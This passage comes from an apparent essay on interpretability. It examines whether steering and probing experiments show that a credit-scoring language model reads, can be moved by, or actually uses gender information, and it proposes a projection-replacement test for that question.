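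This experiment is weakened by a difference in vector length. The added vectors had a length of one, while the steering vectors kept their original length, so the additions may have been comparatively small. In a separate test where the two had equal length, the additions changed Qwen's logits 85 to 105 percent as much as steering did, and Llama's 54 to 84 percent as much. Random perpendicular vectors therefore do affect the model's logits, even if the classifiers rate the resulting texts similarly. The estimate that most dimensions have no effect is also doubtful. It came from the hidden states of 200 prompts, which can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95 percent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear unused regardless of how the model uses them.

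The narrower conclusion, that a credit slope of −5 does not show that the vector represents gender, is still sound. It agrees with the earlier finding that nearly perpendicular vectors for one behaviour can have similar average effects. Showing that the vector represents gender requires other evidence, such as the correlation with names. The two gender vectors that Cyberey and colleagues built from different datasets also had cosines of 0.86 to 0.97, so the extraction was at least consistent, though both vectors could include the same unrelated differences.

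### Readable, able to change the output, and used

A claim that a model "represents gender" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. For a credit model, they are:

- *Readable*: the hidden states reveal whether the applicant is a woman or a man.
- *Able to change the output*: moving the hidden states along the gender direction changes the credit decision.
- *Used*: on ordinary files, the difference between a woman's and a man's hidden states along that direction contributes to the decision.

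In the approximation above, gender is readable along the direction if λ_w and λ_m differ consistently, and it can change the output if the slope isn't zero. Gender is used only if both conditions hold for the same real files, because its contribution to the output is the difference multiplied by the slope.

Even when a classifier seems to read information from a model's representations, the result can be misleading. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots, gives the example of a classifier that seems to locate whichever object the robot should pick up. If every training example used a red mug, the classifier may only have learned to locate red mugs. The paper therefore checks whether the same classifier still works after a controlled change to the input, and treats whether the model acts on the information as a separate question. For gender,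 a comparable test would swap the applicant's gender and check whether the classifier's answer changed too.

Information that can be read from a model's hidden states often doesn't affect its output. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed models through training and found that directions become readable long before they can affect the output. At most model sizes and stages of training, they had no such effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work on medical triage in which hidden states distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model use this information.

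*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that, in models that handle text, images and sound, steering a concept worked best at a different layer from reading it. Its explanation is that a concept is easiest to read once the model has fully worked it out, but by then there may be little computation left for a change to affect. The credit audit uses the layer where the projections best match the model's answers about gender. A flat slope at that layer could therefore mean that the intervention came too late, and an auditor should try earlier layers before concluding that the decision doesn't depend on gender.

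*Representation Without Control* (2026) recommends combining reading and steering because together they give stronger evidence than either alone. But they still don't show that the model uses a concept if they are done on different kinds of text. The credit audit has this gap because it removes the gender line before steering, so it never tests what the model does with that line.

A more direct test would use two versions of a file, one that says "female" and one that says "male". It would replace the "female" version's projection on the gender direction at each position with the projection from the "male" version, and leave the rest of the hidden state alone. If the two versions originally differed by 3 percentage points in the probability of bad credit and now differ by 0.5, most of the difference came through this direction. If they still differ by 3 points, the model gets its information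 about gender in some other way. The same replacement along random directions should leave the difference almost unchanged. This test needs no choice of λ, and each projection comes from a real file, though its combination with the rest of the hidden state may still be unusual.
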